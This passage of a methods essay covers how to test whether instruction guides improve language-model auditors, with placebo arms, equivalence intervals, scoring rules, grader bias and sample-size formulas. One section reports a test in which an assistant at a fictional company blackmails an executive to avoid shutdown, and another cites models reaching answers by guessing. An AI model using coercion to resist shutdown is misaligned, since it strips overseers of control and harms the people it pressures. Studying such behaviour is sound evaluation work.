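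| Added instruction | Gain over no added instruction (83.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ban on filler words | +6.0 points |
| Ban on "to have" | +5.0 |
| Advice to check assumptions, weigh counterarguments and so on | +4.2 |
| Ban on "to be" | +3.7 |

The filler ban, which was meant as a control, ranked first overall. Jehu-Appiah suggests that any rule that disrupts a model's habitual phrasing improves its reasoning, and that trivial rules do so with the least downside. This explanation was proposed after the results were in, and the experiment does not test it against simpler ones, such as that any extra instruction helps. The ranking is also uncertain, because the filler ban came first or joint first in only three of the six models, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with it than without it. The largest gain, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 59% to 83%, is based on 182 of the 520 planned replies in the control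 arm and 243 in the other, so missing replies may explain part of it. Among replies that fully obeyed the ban, though, the overall gain was 6.7 points, and it would still be about 5.7 without Gemini.

The advice to check assumptions scored four points higher than no added instruction but lower than the filler ban, so it would have looked harmful if the filler ban had been the only comparison. Experimenters therefore need both a placebo and a plain request with no added instruction. Comparing the guide with the plain request shows whether it is worth using, and comparing it with the placebo shows whether its content is the reason. A firm might sensibly keep a guide that does no better than its placebo, but it might as well use the shorter of the two texts.

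A placebo also fails if it differs from the guide in more than content. If the guide is stern and the placebo is polite, an effect of the tone can be mistaken for an effect of the advice. A strict tone alone can raise false alarms, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri's strictness prime did. The number of instructions matters too, because a page of prose and a page of forty commands can be equally long but make very different demands. The experimenter can count the commands, headings, warnings and tokens in both documents and publish the counts. İşcan calls the coding placebo length-matched but has not yet published token counts.

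The placebo may reveal the guide's topic. If the guide teaches the auditor to find duplicate payments and the placebo explains how to file duplicate paperwork, the placebo may prime the auditor to look for duplicates almost as well as the guide does. Comparing the two will then understate what the guide adds. A simple check is to show only the placebo to a fresh model and ask which faults an auditor who had read it would probably look for. If the model lists the planted faults more often than it does for an unrelated document, the placebo needs rewriting.

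A placebo can also remove too much. In the pilot of İşcan's repair study, the placebo left out both the task and the error information, so the model was asked to repair a program without being told what the program was for. Any real feedback would have done better than that. İşcan restored the task before the main run, but the same mistake would be easy to make in an audit, for instance by deleting the 0.35 cap from the instructions along with the advice on how to check it.

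Confusion about what the placebo holds fixed is harder to spot. AI agents planned and ran one investigation by themselves, varying the prompt in a test where an assistant at a fictional company can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The standard prompt encourages the assistant to work independently of its user. One arm deleted that encouragement, and the placebo arm replaced it with a neutral sentence about maintaining the assistant's workspace. GPT-4.1 used the executive's secret as leverage in 85% of 40 runs with the standard prompt, 88% with the deletion and 90% with the placebo. But open threats to the executive fell from 30% of runs to 12% with the deletion and 10% with the placebo.

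The placebo and the deletion both remove the encouragement, so if the encouragement produced the open threats, both arms should show fewer of them, and both did. The agents had wrongly reasoned that, if the encouragement mattered, only the deletion would change the threats. When the tested text is already part of the standard prompt, comparing the standard prompt with the placebo measures the effect of the content at equal length, and comparing the placebo with the deletion measures the effect of shortening the prompt. To test whether any edit would have reduced the threats, the experimenter would have to replace an unrelated sentence with another neutral one. The reduction may also be due to chance, because it was the strongest result among 12 comparisons and was not significant after correction for that number.

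In a later run with 80 conversations per arm, the model aimed the secret at the executive in 81% of conversations with the standard prompt and 55% when it was warned that its private notes were monitored. The difference is solid, but the run had no other comparison arm, so a neutral change to the same passage might have caused part of the drop.

Two mechanical failures can make a guide look useless. A search-and-replace command that finds no exact match leaves the prompt unchanged and reports no error, which turns the treated arm into a second control arm. Some software also truncates long prompts without warning. İşcan's full guide takes about 4,900 tokens, and one way of running the small model would have kept only 2,048. The experimenter should save the prompt that the model actually received in each arm and check that the arms differ where they should.

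### When "no difference" means no effect

A guide that fails to beat its placebo may have worthless content, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the benefit. A p-value above 0.05 does not distinguish these, but an interval can if the experimenter has decided how small a benefit would be too small to matter. If that margin is 5 points and the interval for the guide minus the placebo runs from −2 to +3, any benefit from the content is too small to matter. If the interval runs from −4 to +9, the guide may well be useful. By this standard, İşcan declines to call the guide and the placebo equivalent on the small model. The guide and its headings tied exactly, but they don't meet the standard for equivalence either, because the interval for their difference runs from −6.1 to +6.1.

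The width depends mostly on how often two arms disagree. If both arms judge the same N cases and differ on a share D of them, then for a true difference near zero the 95% interval extends about

1.96 × √(D/N)

on each side. The guide and the headings disagreed on 24 of 164 tasks, so D is 0.146 and the formula gives 5.9 points, close to the published 6.1. With that rate of disagreement and a true difference of exactly zero, an experimenter would need about 600 tasks for an 80% chance that the whole interval fits inside ±5 points, and about 3,800 for ±2. In an audit, these numbers apply separately to faulty and clean cases.

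The repair study's 40 tasks were too few to settle whether real error information helps more than another task's errors. The two gave different results on only six tasks, four favouring the real information and two favouring the other task's errors. With six disagreements, a one-sided test would reach significance only if the real information did better on all six, since five to one gives p = 0.11. İşcan therefore does not claim that the two are equivalent. The registered goal was a lead of five tasks, which the design could detect only if the effect was large.

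Lukassen and colleagues use a variant of this idea. They treat an effect as negligible if it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by between 0.84 and 1.20, roughly 5 percentage points either way, and they accept "no effect" only if 95% of the probability falls in that range. For real explanations in the placebo experiment, the estimate was 1.24, with a 95% range from 0.68 to 2.28. That range includes both substantial benefit and substantial harm, so the experiment found no evidence that the explanations helped but did not show that they don't.

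Comparisons with a placebo usually need more cases than comparisons with no document, because the placebo itself produces part of the gain. On the small coding model, the guide scored 22 points higher than the plain request but only 2.4 points higher than the placebo. An experiment just large enough to detect the first difference would almost always miss the second, so a firm that chose its sample size that way would conclude that its guide was no better than a placebo, whether or not that was true.

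A narrow interval does not show that a guide is ineffective if the scores had no room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced narrow intervals because it solved nearly everything under every prompt. Before comparing a guide with its placebo, the experimenter should check on a few pilot cases that the auditor still misses faults and raises false alarms under the plain request. Including an arm that should work, such as one that names the planted faults, also helps. If that arm does no better than the plain request, the test could not have detected a good guide either.

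## Fixing in advance what counts as a finding

Even with well-matched arms and enough cases, which arm did better depends on which reports the experimenter counts as hits. If the planted fault is a wrong exchange rate and the auditor writes "line 7 looks odd", one experimenter may count that as a hit and another as a miss.

### Five rules and three winners

Suppose the invoice firm plants one fault in each of 20 invoices by converting a sum at March's exchange rate when the contract requires April's. One arm gets a plain request, one gets a list of fault types that includes currency errors, and one gets a guide to checking invoices line by line. The first table sorts the invented reports by what they contain. In its examples, the fault is on line 7.

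| Report on one invoice | Rules it satisfies | Plain request | List of types | Line-by-line guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | None | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| "Line 2 looks expensive" | Any flag | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| "Line 3 uses the wrong exchange rate" | Any flag, type | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| "Line 7 may be a duplicate" | Any flag, place | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| "Line 7 uses the dollar rate for a sum in pounds" | Any flag, type, place | 0 | 3 | 1 |
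| "Line 7 uses March's rate instead of April's", plus a baseless finding | All but the exact set | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| "Line 7 uses March's rate instead of April's" | All five | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Adding up the reports that satisfy each rule gives the scores out of 20.

| What counts as a hit | Plain request | List of types | Line-by-line guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 10 | **20** | 17 |
| The right type of fault | 9 | **17** | 12 |
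| The right place | 10 | 10 | **16** |
| The right reason | 9 | 7 | **11** |
| Exactly the right set of findings | **8** | 2 | 3 |

All 20 planted faults are currency errors, so an auditor that wrote "wrong exchange rate" on every invoice would pass the type rule without reading any of them. The plain request scores highest under the exact-set rule because its auditors report nothing on half the invoices and rarely report baseless faults on the rest. Under the same rule, Xue's better auditor fell from 78 complete answers to 21.

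The right criterion for a finding depends on what the firm does with the reports. If a clerk rechecks every flagged invoice in full, any flag is enough. If the clerk checks only the line named in the report, the report must name the right line, and if software corrects the sum automatically, the reason must be right. Requiring the exact set of findings makes sense only where extra findings are costly and the answer key is complete.

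### Matched controls and stated reasons

Any rule for what counts as a finding has to apply to clean cases as well. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had four models check whether answers cited documents that were still in force. They took 48 internet standards (RFCs) that the publisher's index lists as replaced by a newer one. For each, they wrote a faulty answer that cites the old standard after its replacement, and three correct answers. One cites the new standard, one cites the old standard for a date before the replacement existed, and one cites a different old standard that a newer one had amended but not replaced.

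These controls reveal shortcuts that a catch rate alone would not. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, but it was mostly objecting to old documents, since it also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that were correct for their earlier date.

Each finding had to give a reason from a fixed list, and a fault counted as caught only if a finding named the cited document and gave as the reason that it had been replaced. The table gives results out of 48 when the models had both documents' abstracts. Correct answers here are those that cite the new standard.

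| Model | Faults with any finding | Faults with the right reason | Correct answers with any finding | Correct answers called out of date or not yet published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 46 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 43 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 31 | 19 | 0 |

The rule greatly changes the false alarms but has little effect on the catches. With the correction for zero counts, Claude's d′ is 1.05 if any finding counts and 3.04 if only the relevant reason does. Shah and colleagues suspect that their question provoked the other objections by using the old standard's title while the answer cited the new one, but they did not test this.

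The number of catches also depends on the scoring rule when the auditor has less information. In the pilot, Gemini saw the citation without the documents and flagged all 24 faults, but gave the right reason for 11. In an earlier case study on Indian rooftop-solar rules, counting any finding as a catch raised the catch rates of seven models by 19 to 74 points. The answer key in that study failed the researchers' own checks, and they draw no conclusion from the result, which would otherwise seem to be the strongest evidence for scoring by reason.

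### Rules written after reading the reports

An experimenter who reads the reports before defining a hit is likely to borrow the definition's wording from the reports that look most obviously right. Suppose a guide teaches auditors to call the planted fault a "rate-date mismatch", while auditors given the plain request write "this should use April's rate". After reading twenty reports of rate-date mismatches, the experimenter defines a hit as a finding that identifies a rate-date mismatch. A keyword search would then reject every correct finding from the plain-request auditors, and a model that grades by this definition may reject some of them. Wording alone can earn credit, as when İşcan's judge gave 10 of 20 points to an output that contained only the tested guide's labels.

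A rule based on facts avoids this. For the firm, a finding could count as a hit if the auditor names the faulty line and, in any words, either says that the rate comes from the wrong month or gives the right rate. The experimenter can test the rule by rewriting a few findings from each arm in the other arm's vocabulary and checking that the grades stay the same.

Choosing the rule after seeing the results also makes a false positive more likely. If two arms are equally good and the experimenter tries five independent rules, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk that at least one shows a difference is 23%. The risk is lower if the rules overlap, but still above 5%.

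Self-findings need a separate rule because no planted fault corresponds to them. "I may have been too lenient" describes the audit, so it should count neither as a hit nor as a false alarm on the invoice. "I overlooked that line 7 uses March's rate" is harder to classify because it also contains a correct finding about the invoice. The firm could score that invoice finding only in a separate count of what the auditor added after being asked to reflect, and check the auditor's claim that it overlooked the error against the log, like any other self-finding.

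### Findings and overall grades

An auditor can report a serious fault and still give the work a good grade. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose publishing research as structured packages that AI agents can check, with an automated reviewer for the objective parts. Their auditor flagged 22 of 23 serious faults they had inserted, but its grades barely changed. In an experiment that compared grades, this auditor would have looked almost useless. The researchers advise collecting the findings and using a rule to compute the verdict from them.

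Other judges also give overall verdicts that their detailed scores mostly fail to explain. According to *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-32B scored answers on separate criteria and also gave overall verdicts, and the criterion scores explained less than 10% of the variation in those verdicts.

The firm's rule might be to hold payment if the report includes any finding of a wrong amount, and otherwise to pay. The firm can change the rule later and apply the new one to old reports without rerunning the audit. But false alarms carry through to the computed verdict, so an auditor that wrongly disputes an amount on 24% of clean invoices would hold up 24% of clean payments.

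### Errors in the answer key and the grader

Planted faults can be defective before any auditor reads them. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a Turkish and English test set in which a model wrote false answers to pair with true ones. A limit on output length cut some of the false answers to a few words, which produced a statistically robust 32-point effect unrelated to how the judges handled the two languages. Reading a sample of the planted faults before the experiment would have exposed the truncation.

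Answer keys written by people contain errors too. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models reach the right answer to a science problem by guessing or searching instead of deriving it. An auditor model looked for such shortcuts, and experts labelled 300 of the same solutions without seeing its verdicts. The experts found that about 3% of the problems were defective, with a wrong reference answer or no possible solution. Two of the defects led the auditor to wrongly flag a model for cheating when it was responding oddly to an impossible problem.

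A 3% error rate in the "clean" labels inflates false-alarm rates more than it seems to, and it does so most for good auditors. Suppose 3% of the firm's "clean" invoices contain a real fault. An auditor that catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of truly clean invoices will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, and a perfect auditor will appear to have a rate of 3%.

The auditor that Ren and colleagues first built also rewarded solutions for looking rigorous. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that 987,643 was prime, when it equals 23 × 23 × 1,867. The expert did the arithmetic, but the auditor accepted the claim. A grader of audit reports could make the same mistake with a finding that cites clause numbers and calculations, so it should be given the invoice and the planted fault and check the finding's facts against them.

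Stricter rules also make grading harder. Ren and colleagues' auditor and the experts flagged the same 67 solutions, but agreed on the type of shortcut in only 48% of them. Under a right-type rule, about half of these catches would have counted as misses. In the rooftop-solar study, a person applying the right-reason rule by hand agreed with the scoring program on 35 of 50 replies (70%), while the researchers had planned to require 95%. A firm that scores by type should therefore choose types that two people can reliably tell apart, and test this by having them sort a pilot sample.

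A grader with high overall accuracy can still favour one arm. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point and reports that the grader wrongly credited responses most often in one arm, although it checked only 48 responses per arm and used reference labels from another language model. Suppose half the findings are correct in each arm of the firm's study, and the grader accepts 95% of the correct ones in both. If it also accepts 5% of the wrong findings from the plain request and 25% of the wrong ones from the guide, the arms will score 50% and 60%. The grader is right 90% of the time overall, yet the ten-point gain comes entirely from its errors. People should therefore check a sample of the grader's decisions from each arm separately. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical model that estimates the grader's bias together with the effect under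 study.

Those who correct the answer key also need to work blind. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), AI agents checked the answer key of a test on Mexican regulations, with files that included the tested models' answers and a judge's verdicts on them. An agent that knows a good model failed a question has a reason to suspect the question. The researchers acknowledge this problem and propose a blind recheck, but did not run one.

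### Rating scales with a top and a bottom

The limits of a rating scale can create a false difference in sensitivity between arms. Suppose auditors grade invoices from 1 to 5, and a fault lowers their underlying impression by 2.5 points in both arms. Auditors given a plain request rate clean invoices 4.5 and faulty ones 2. Auditors given a strict guide rate clean invoices 3 and would rate faulty ones 0.5, but the scale stops at 1. The measured drop is 2.5 points in the first arm and 2 in the second, so the strict auditors wrongly appear less sensitive to faults.

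Judges also use the ends of a scale differently. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots encourage users' one-sided attachment to them, by subtracting scores in control conversations from scores in matched test conversations. Two judge models scored the same conversations. The first gave the controls an average of 0.29. The second rarely gave a 0, and its average for the controls was 1.21. With the second judge, significant results on one hypothesis fell from 22 of 24 to 12, and the effects for both Claude models turned negative. The ranking of the chatbots hardly changed, so the researchers claim only the ranking and treat the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

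One statistical remedy is a Tobit model, which treats a rating at the end of the scale as "at least this extreme" and estimates how far beyond it the answer would have gone. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applies this model to people's attitudes after they read personalised AI-written scenarios about policy risks. In one experiment, the scenarios raised the share of top ratings by 7 to 11 points, and the Tobit estimates were higher than the ordinary ones. But for the one item with both figures available, the estimate rose only from 0.49 to 0.53 standard deviations.

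Limited room on the rating scale does not always explain a change in scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested whether judges lowered their scores only because those scores had started near the top, and found that scores also dropped when they had started lower. An experimenter can check for limited room in advance by having the auditor rate work of known quality, as Guerra and colleagues did. When their judges had the answer key, they rated correct answers 4.90 out of 5 on average, which leaves almost no room for a higher score. Counting planted faults avoids the problem unless an auditor finds nearly all or none of them.

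### Two runs of the same auditor

Some changes between arms would also appear between two runs of the same arm. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an unchanged Qwen3-8B the same 200 maths problems twice, at the setting that should make its answers repeatable. The model seemed to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six others. Much of this came from the server processing many requests together, which can slightly alter the results. In a separate test, 16 of 200 verdicts changed when requests went out 64 at a time, and four when they went out one at a time.

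Xu and colleagues then sampled 128 answers to each problem to estimate how often the model solved it. By that measure, the unchanged model lost one problem and gained none.

Two runs of the same auditor can find different faults by chance, and the difference tends to be larger for less consistent auditors. If an auditor has a 90% chance of catching each of 100 planted faults, two runs will on average each catch nine that the other misses. A report that the guide found nine faults the plain request missed is therefore no evidence for the guide unless it also gives the number that only the plain request found. The firm should run the plain request twice and publish the differences as a baseline.

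One such comparison may not be enough. Xu and colleagues also counted problems that the model had never solved in 128 attempts but solved at least once in the next 128. The unchanged model did this on 7 of 25 problems. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but across 110 comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, 5.8% of such problems still passed. Estimates of this error rate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% with four baseline runs, and it took nine runs for them to stay within two percentage points of the figure from all eleven. Measuring rare events takes more repeats than measuring an average hit rate.

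### What to freeze

The firm should settle the following before it sees any report from the main experiment.

| Decision | What the firm might write down |
|---|---|
| Matching rule | A hit names the faulty line and says that the rate is from the wrong month, or gives the right rate. The same kind of finding on a clean invoice is a false alarm. |
| Grader | One model and one prompt. It sees the invoice, the planted fault if there is one, and a single finding, with nothing to identify the arm. |
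| Exclusions | An invoice with a wrong answer key leaves every arm. An unreadable report counts as a miss on a faulty invoice and a false alarm on a clean one. |
| Main contrast | d′ with the guide minus d′ with the placebo, at three passes each. |
| Other tests | A named list, with a correction for their number. |
| Conclusions | The sentence to publish for each possible result. |

If the guide changes how auditors write, the grader may be able to recognize the arm even when its name is hidden. To reduce this risk, a program can cut every finding down to the line, the alleged fault and the evidence, then shuffle the findings from all arms. The experimenter can check the blinding by asking a fresh model to guess the arm from these shortened findings. If the model guesses well above chance, the grader could too.

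Exclusions need a rule because they can leave the arms with different cases. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of bias in simulated hiring and other decisions, the wording of the instructions seemed to change the bias, but the effect disappeared when the comparison included only applications common to both wordings.

If a study names its main contrast in advance, that contrast can be tested without correcting for the other tests, which share a correction among themselves. Holm's method sorts the p-values of a group of tests and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. Shah and colleagues ran 12 tests comparing ways of presenting a faulty record to their models. With one change in presentation, Claude recovered eight catches and lost none, which gives p = 0.008 before correction. Four of the other tests had smaller p-values, so Holm's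 method multiplied this one by eight, to 0.062. The researchers therefore did not call the improvement significant, although it recovered nearly everything that Claude had lost.

For the rooftop-solar study, Shah and colleagues also wrote 14 possible conclusions in advance. They would report a nonsignificant test of whether models followed a wrong record as "We found no evidence of deference", and never as showing that a model does not defer. Another conclusion, for a negative result, was that adding the reviewer to a correct record made review worse. Gemma got this result, doing 45 points worse than a simple lookup. The researchers then noticed that most of Gemma's false alarms concerned matters a lookup cannot raise, and the gap fell to 6 points when they counted only the others. They published the planned conclusion along with this reason not to believe it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026),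 a preregistered study of essay grading, likewise reports two planned tests with null results.

A plan needs a date that outsiders can check, so a public registry is best. Shah and colleagues kept their plan in a private repository and later released the times of the entries. This is better than an undated plan, but readers have to trust them. They had also run a pilot on the same standards, using all 48 for one model and 24 for the others, so they knew something about the material when they wrote the plan. Tuning on one set of cases and testing on another is safer. Liu and Gao found that their best instruction for handling false notes failed to replicate on new code.

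### Real faults outside the answer key

One objection to a fixed rule is that it penalizes an auditor for noticing more than the experimenter did. A genuine fault that nobody planted counts as a false alarm, so a guide that helps auditors notice unexpected things may look worse than its placebo. This does happen. One of Xue's edits broke a second rule that the answer key omitted, and some of the amended standards that Shah and colleagues' models flagged had newer protocol versions that a reader might reasonably prefer.

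The fixed score should still stand, with a separate exploratory count beside it. Someone who does not know which arm each finding came from checks every unmatched finding against the invoice, or a random sample from each arm if there are too many. Checking only the arm that seems promising would bring back the bias the fixed rule was meant to prevent. Suppose the plain request produces 40 unmatched findings, of which six prove real, and the guide produces 120, of which nine do. The guide then yields three more real faults and 77 more baseless accusations, which the firm can weigh against each other.

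If a fault turns up in an invoice that was supposed to be clean, the experimenter should report the main score for every arm both with and without that invoice. The experimenter can then add the new kind of fault to the next study's answer key and test the auditors on new cases of it.

Shah and colleagues kept their original scoring rule after an unexpected result. When a record wrongly listed a replaced standard as in force, Gemini's catches fell from 23 of 24 to 1, and its other 23 replies contained no finding. A reader pointed out that the list of reasons had no option for a disagreement between the record and the documents. The researchers added one, reran the test and labelled the rerun exploratory. Gemini chose the new reason for 14 of the 24 faults, while the other three models chose it for three at most. The researchers reported these replies separately and did not count them as catches,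 so Gemini scored 0 of 24 in the rerun under the original rule.

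## A worked design that combines the controls

Suppose a research lab has written a three-page guide to auditing research code and wants to know whether it helps a language model find faults. Two and a half pages give advice, such as tracing each reported figure back to the raw data and checking a suspicion before reporting it. The other half page lists common types of fault. The lab is also considering asking the auditor to describe what it overlooked. All numbers about this lab are invented, but numbers from named studies are real.

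### The files

The lab collects 240 short analysis programs, each from a different project, and makes three versions of each: a clean one, one with a fault of a type on the guide's list, and one with a fault of another type. The list names three errors that *scicode-lint* (2026), a study of automatic checks for scientific code, gives as examples from research that uses machine learning: data leakage (information from the test data reaches the model during training), incorrect cross-validation (a faulty way of repeatedly testing a model on held-out parts of the data) and missing random seeds (so nobody can repeat a run exactly). The unlisted faults include wrong unit conversions, tables joined on the wrong column and loops that skip the last row.

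Each program comes with a short description of what it should compute, because an auditor can't recognise an error without knowing the intended behaviour. In Dong's study, auditors from three model families never flagged 57 of the faulty programs. Two model raters agreed that in 44 of these, the specification did not determine the behaviour that the hidden tests expected. The description must also match what the file is meant to do. When the prompt opened with a whole research problem, Dong's auditor flagged 68.7% of correct programs over eight readings, in some cases because a program for one step did not solve the whole problem. Naming the step as the task cut the rate to 36.0%.

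The clean versions need checking too. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports that the pipeline's checks stopped 64 of 65 planted defects, but one reviewing agent also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, and most of its objections pointed out real weaknesses. The lab therefore has two people run and read every clean program before any auditor sees it. If they find a problem, they fix it in all three versions.

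### The five arms

| Arm | Document | Request after the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | None | Neutral |
| Placebo | Three pages on naming files and organising folders | Neutral |
| Guide without the list | The advice, with half a page of neutral text where the list was | Neutral |
| Full guide | The advice and the list | Neutral |
| Full guide with reflection | The advice and the list | Reflection |

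Every arm gets the same basic instruction: audit the program, which may have no faults, one or several, against its description. Every arm also gets the same role, because a role alone can change the false-alarm rate. When Ulesov and colleagues changed the role from "auditor" to "skeptical reviewer", one model went from flagging none of 48 clean trading strategies to flagging five, while it caught every flaw in both roles.

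Each audit is a new session with one file, two passes, and the same limits on steps and output. The auditor opens the program one function at a time, and a log records which functions it opened.

The placebo resembles the control in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), a set of plausible instructions, examples and notes that were not meant to help with the data-science tasks. The paper calls this "a control, not a harmless placebo". The bare arm shows whether the lab's own placebo is harmless. The neutral half page makes the guide without the list the same length as the full guide. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had one pair of conditions that differed in both length and content, and they drew no conclusion from it.

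After saving the auditor's report, the lab sends one more message. In the neutral request, the lab asks in what order the auditor read the program, and in the reflection request, it asks what the audit overlooked. The auditor may then submit a revised report. The two full-guide arms are identical until that message, so their first reports serve as repeat runs of the same arm, and any difference between them is due to chance. Printing the reflection request in the guide would require another arm, because an auditor that expects the request may audit differently.

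### What each contrast estimates

| Contrast | What differs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo minus bare instruction | Three pages without audit advice | The effect of any long, serious document |
| Guide without the list minus placebo | The advice | What the advice adds |
| Full guide minus guide without the list | The names of the fault types | What naming faults gains on listed faults and costs on unlisted ones |
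| Reflection request minus neutral request | The last message | Whether the auditor knows what it missed, and whether looking back improves its report |

The effects of the document, the advice and the list add up to the difference between the full guide and the bare instruction. Splitting the total this way can change what the lab should do. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested instruction documents for web-development agents and included an irrelevant text of equal length. Claude Sonnet's score fell by 4.2 points with the real document and by 3.3 with the irrelevant text, so most of the loss came from length. For two other models, the extra length did almost no harm, but the content lowered their scores. Shortening the document would help Sonnet, while the other two need better content.

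The lab names its main test in advance. The test compares the guide without the list against the placebo. It uses the 240 versions with unlisted faults, because good advice should help with faults that nobody thought to list.

### What counts as a finding

To score a hit, the auditor must name the lines that contain the planted fault and either say what goes wrong there or give a correct replacement. If it makes the same accusation about the same lines of the clean version, that is a false alarm. All other findings are counted separately and checked blind.

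The lab counts self-findings separately and credits only those that the log confirms. For example, "I did not read the function that loads the data" earns credit if the log shows that the auditor never opened that function. If the auditor writes "I overlooked the missing seed on line 12", the lab scores the claim about the seed with the revised report.

### How many programs

Each program goes through every arm, so the lab can compare two arms program by program with McNemar's test. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that programs on which both arms succeed or both fail don't show which arm is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the others. In Liu and Gao's final test of checking notes in a separate call, the new method caught 23 flawed functions that the old one missed and missed six that the old one caught. The p-value of 0.002 depends only on those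 29 functions.

Let D be the share of programs on which the two arms differ, and d the difference between their hit rates. For an 80% chance of detecting d at the two-sided 5% level, the lab needs

n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)]² / d²

programs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose the guide catches a fault that the placebo misses in 20% of programs, and the reverse happens in 10%. Then D is 0.30, d is 0.10, and

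n = [1.96 × 0.548 + 0.84 × 0.539]² / 0.01 ≈ 233.

MedCalc's *Sample size calculation* has an example with the same percentages and gives a sample size of 234. A simpler formula in Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives 228. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, compare several approximations and advise aiming for the higher figure. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the "mid-p" version of the test needs at most three more pairs than the standard one, while the exact conditional version has considerably less power. With 240 programs, the lab can lose a few to errors in the answer key and still have enough.

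The lab has to guess D and d, and a small pilot on other programs helps, because the answer depends heavily on both.

| Programs on which the arms differ | Needed for a 10-point effect | Needed for a 5-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 116 | 469 |
| 30% | 234 | 940 |
| 45% | 351 | 1,411 |

These figures are for the hit rate alone. Sensitivity (d′) also depends on the false-alarm rate, which adds noise, so the lab would need more programs to show that d′ rose. If hits go from 50% to 60%, false alarms stay at 9% and the arms differ on 8% of the clean versions, it would need about 600 programs for 80% power on d′. With 240, it has a good chance of confirming a rise in d′ only if hits rise by about 15 points. The lab should decide before the study whether that is enough.

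### Why repeated runs are not new cases

If a study audits 47 programs five times each, the 235 runs should not be treated as separate cases, because a fault that is hard to see in one run is usually hard to see in the next. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating every run as a separate case made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems.

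The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per program and ρ measures how alike those runs are. Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.744, so five runs give a divisor of about 4, and the 235 runs are equivalent to about 59 independent cases. That ρ is for pass rates, and the differences between two arms may vary more from run to run. This would make repeats more useful, and a pilot can measure it. If the lab repeats its audits, it should average the runs for each program before comparing arms. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for the median model by only 14%, so extra money is usually better spent on more programs.

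Different programs can also be too similar. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems and measured how much a model's score varied from set to set. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. Software repositories had a weaker effect, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. The lab therefore takes each program from a different project. It also writes each fault by hand, since one standard edit pasted into 240 programs would be close to a single template.

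The three versions of a program are also related, so the lab tests listed and unlisted faults separately. Wherever it combines versions, it computes intervals by resampling whole programs.

### A real improvement

Each pair of percentages in the tables below gives the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The reflection arm comes later because its first reports should match those of the full guide.

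| Arm | Listed faults | d′ | Unlisted faults | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 48% and 9% | 1.29 | 46% and 9% | 1.24 |
| Placebo | 49% and 10% | 1.26 | 47% and 9% | 1.27 |
| Guide without the list | 63% and 9% | 1.67 | 62% and 9% | 1.65 |
| Full guide | 74% and 10% | 1.92 | 61% and 9% | 1.62 |

The model did about as well with the placebo as with no document. The advice raised detection of unlisted faults by 15 points without raising false alarms. Given the guide without the list, the model found 54 unlisted faults that it missed with the placebo, and missed 18 that it found with the placebo (p < 0.001). The 95% interval for the rise in d′ is about 0.1 to 0.7, so the lab can say that the advice made the model a better auditor, but not by how much. Adding the list raised detection of listed faults by another 11 points, and any drop in detection of unlisted faults was too small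 to see here.

### Priming only

| Arm | Listed faults | d′ | Unlisted faults | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 48% and 9% | 1.29 | 46% and 9% | 1.24 |
| Placebo | 49% and 10% | 1.26 | 47% and 9% | 1.27 |
| Guide without the list | 50% and 10% | 1.28 | 47% and 10% | 1.21 |
| Full guide | 71% and 24% | 1.26 | 39% and 7% | 1.20 |

If the lab had planted only listed faults and compared the full guide with the bare instruction, it would have reported a rise in hits from 48% to 71%. The guide without the list matches the placebo, so the advice has no effect. The list makes the auditor report leakage, bad cross-validation and missing seeds on weaker evidence, and the criterion, c, for these faults falls from 0.64 to 0.08. The auditor also becomes more reluctant to report other faults, and its hit rate for them falls by eight points. Sensitivity hardly changes for either group of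 faults.

A fault list doesn't have to work this way. Ulesov and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the code of their trading strategies with and without a list of flaw types. Without the list, it caught 35 of 48 flaws and flagged 45 of 48 clean strategies. With the list, it caught all 48 flaws and flagged 10 clean strategies, a large gain in sensitivity. But every planted flaw was of a listed type, so their study can't show how much the list would have hurt detection of other flaws. The lab includes 240 unlisted faults to measure this.

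### Manufactured self-findings

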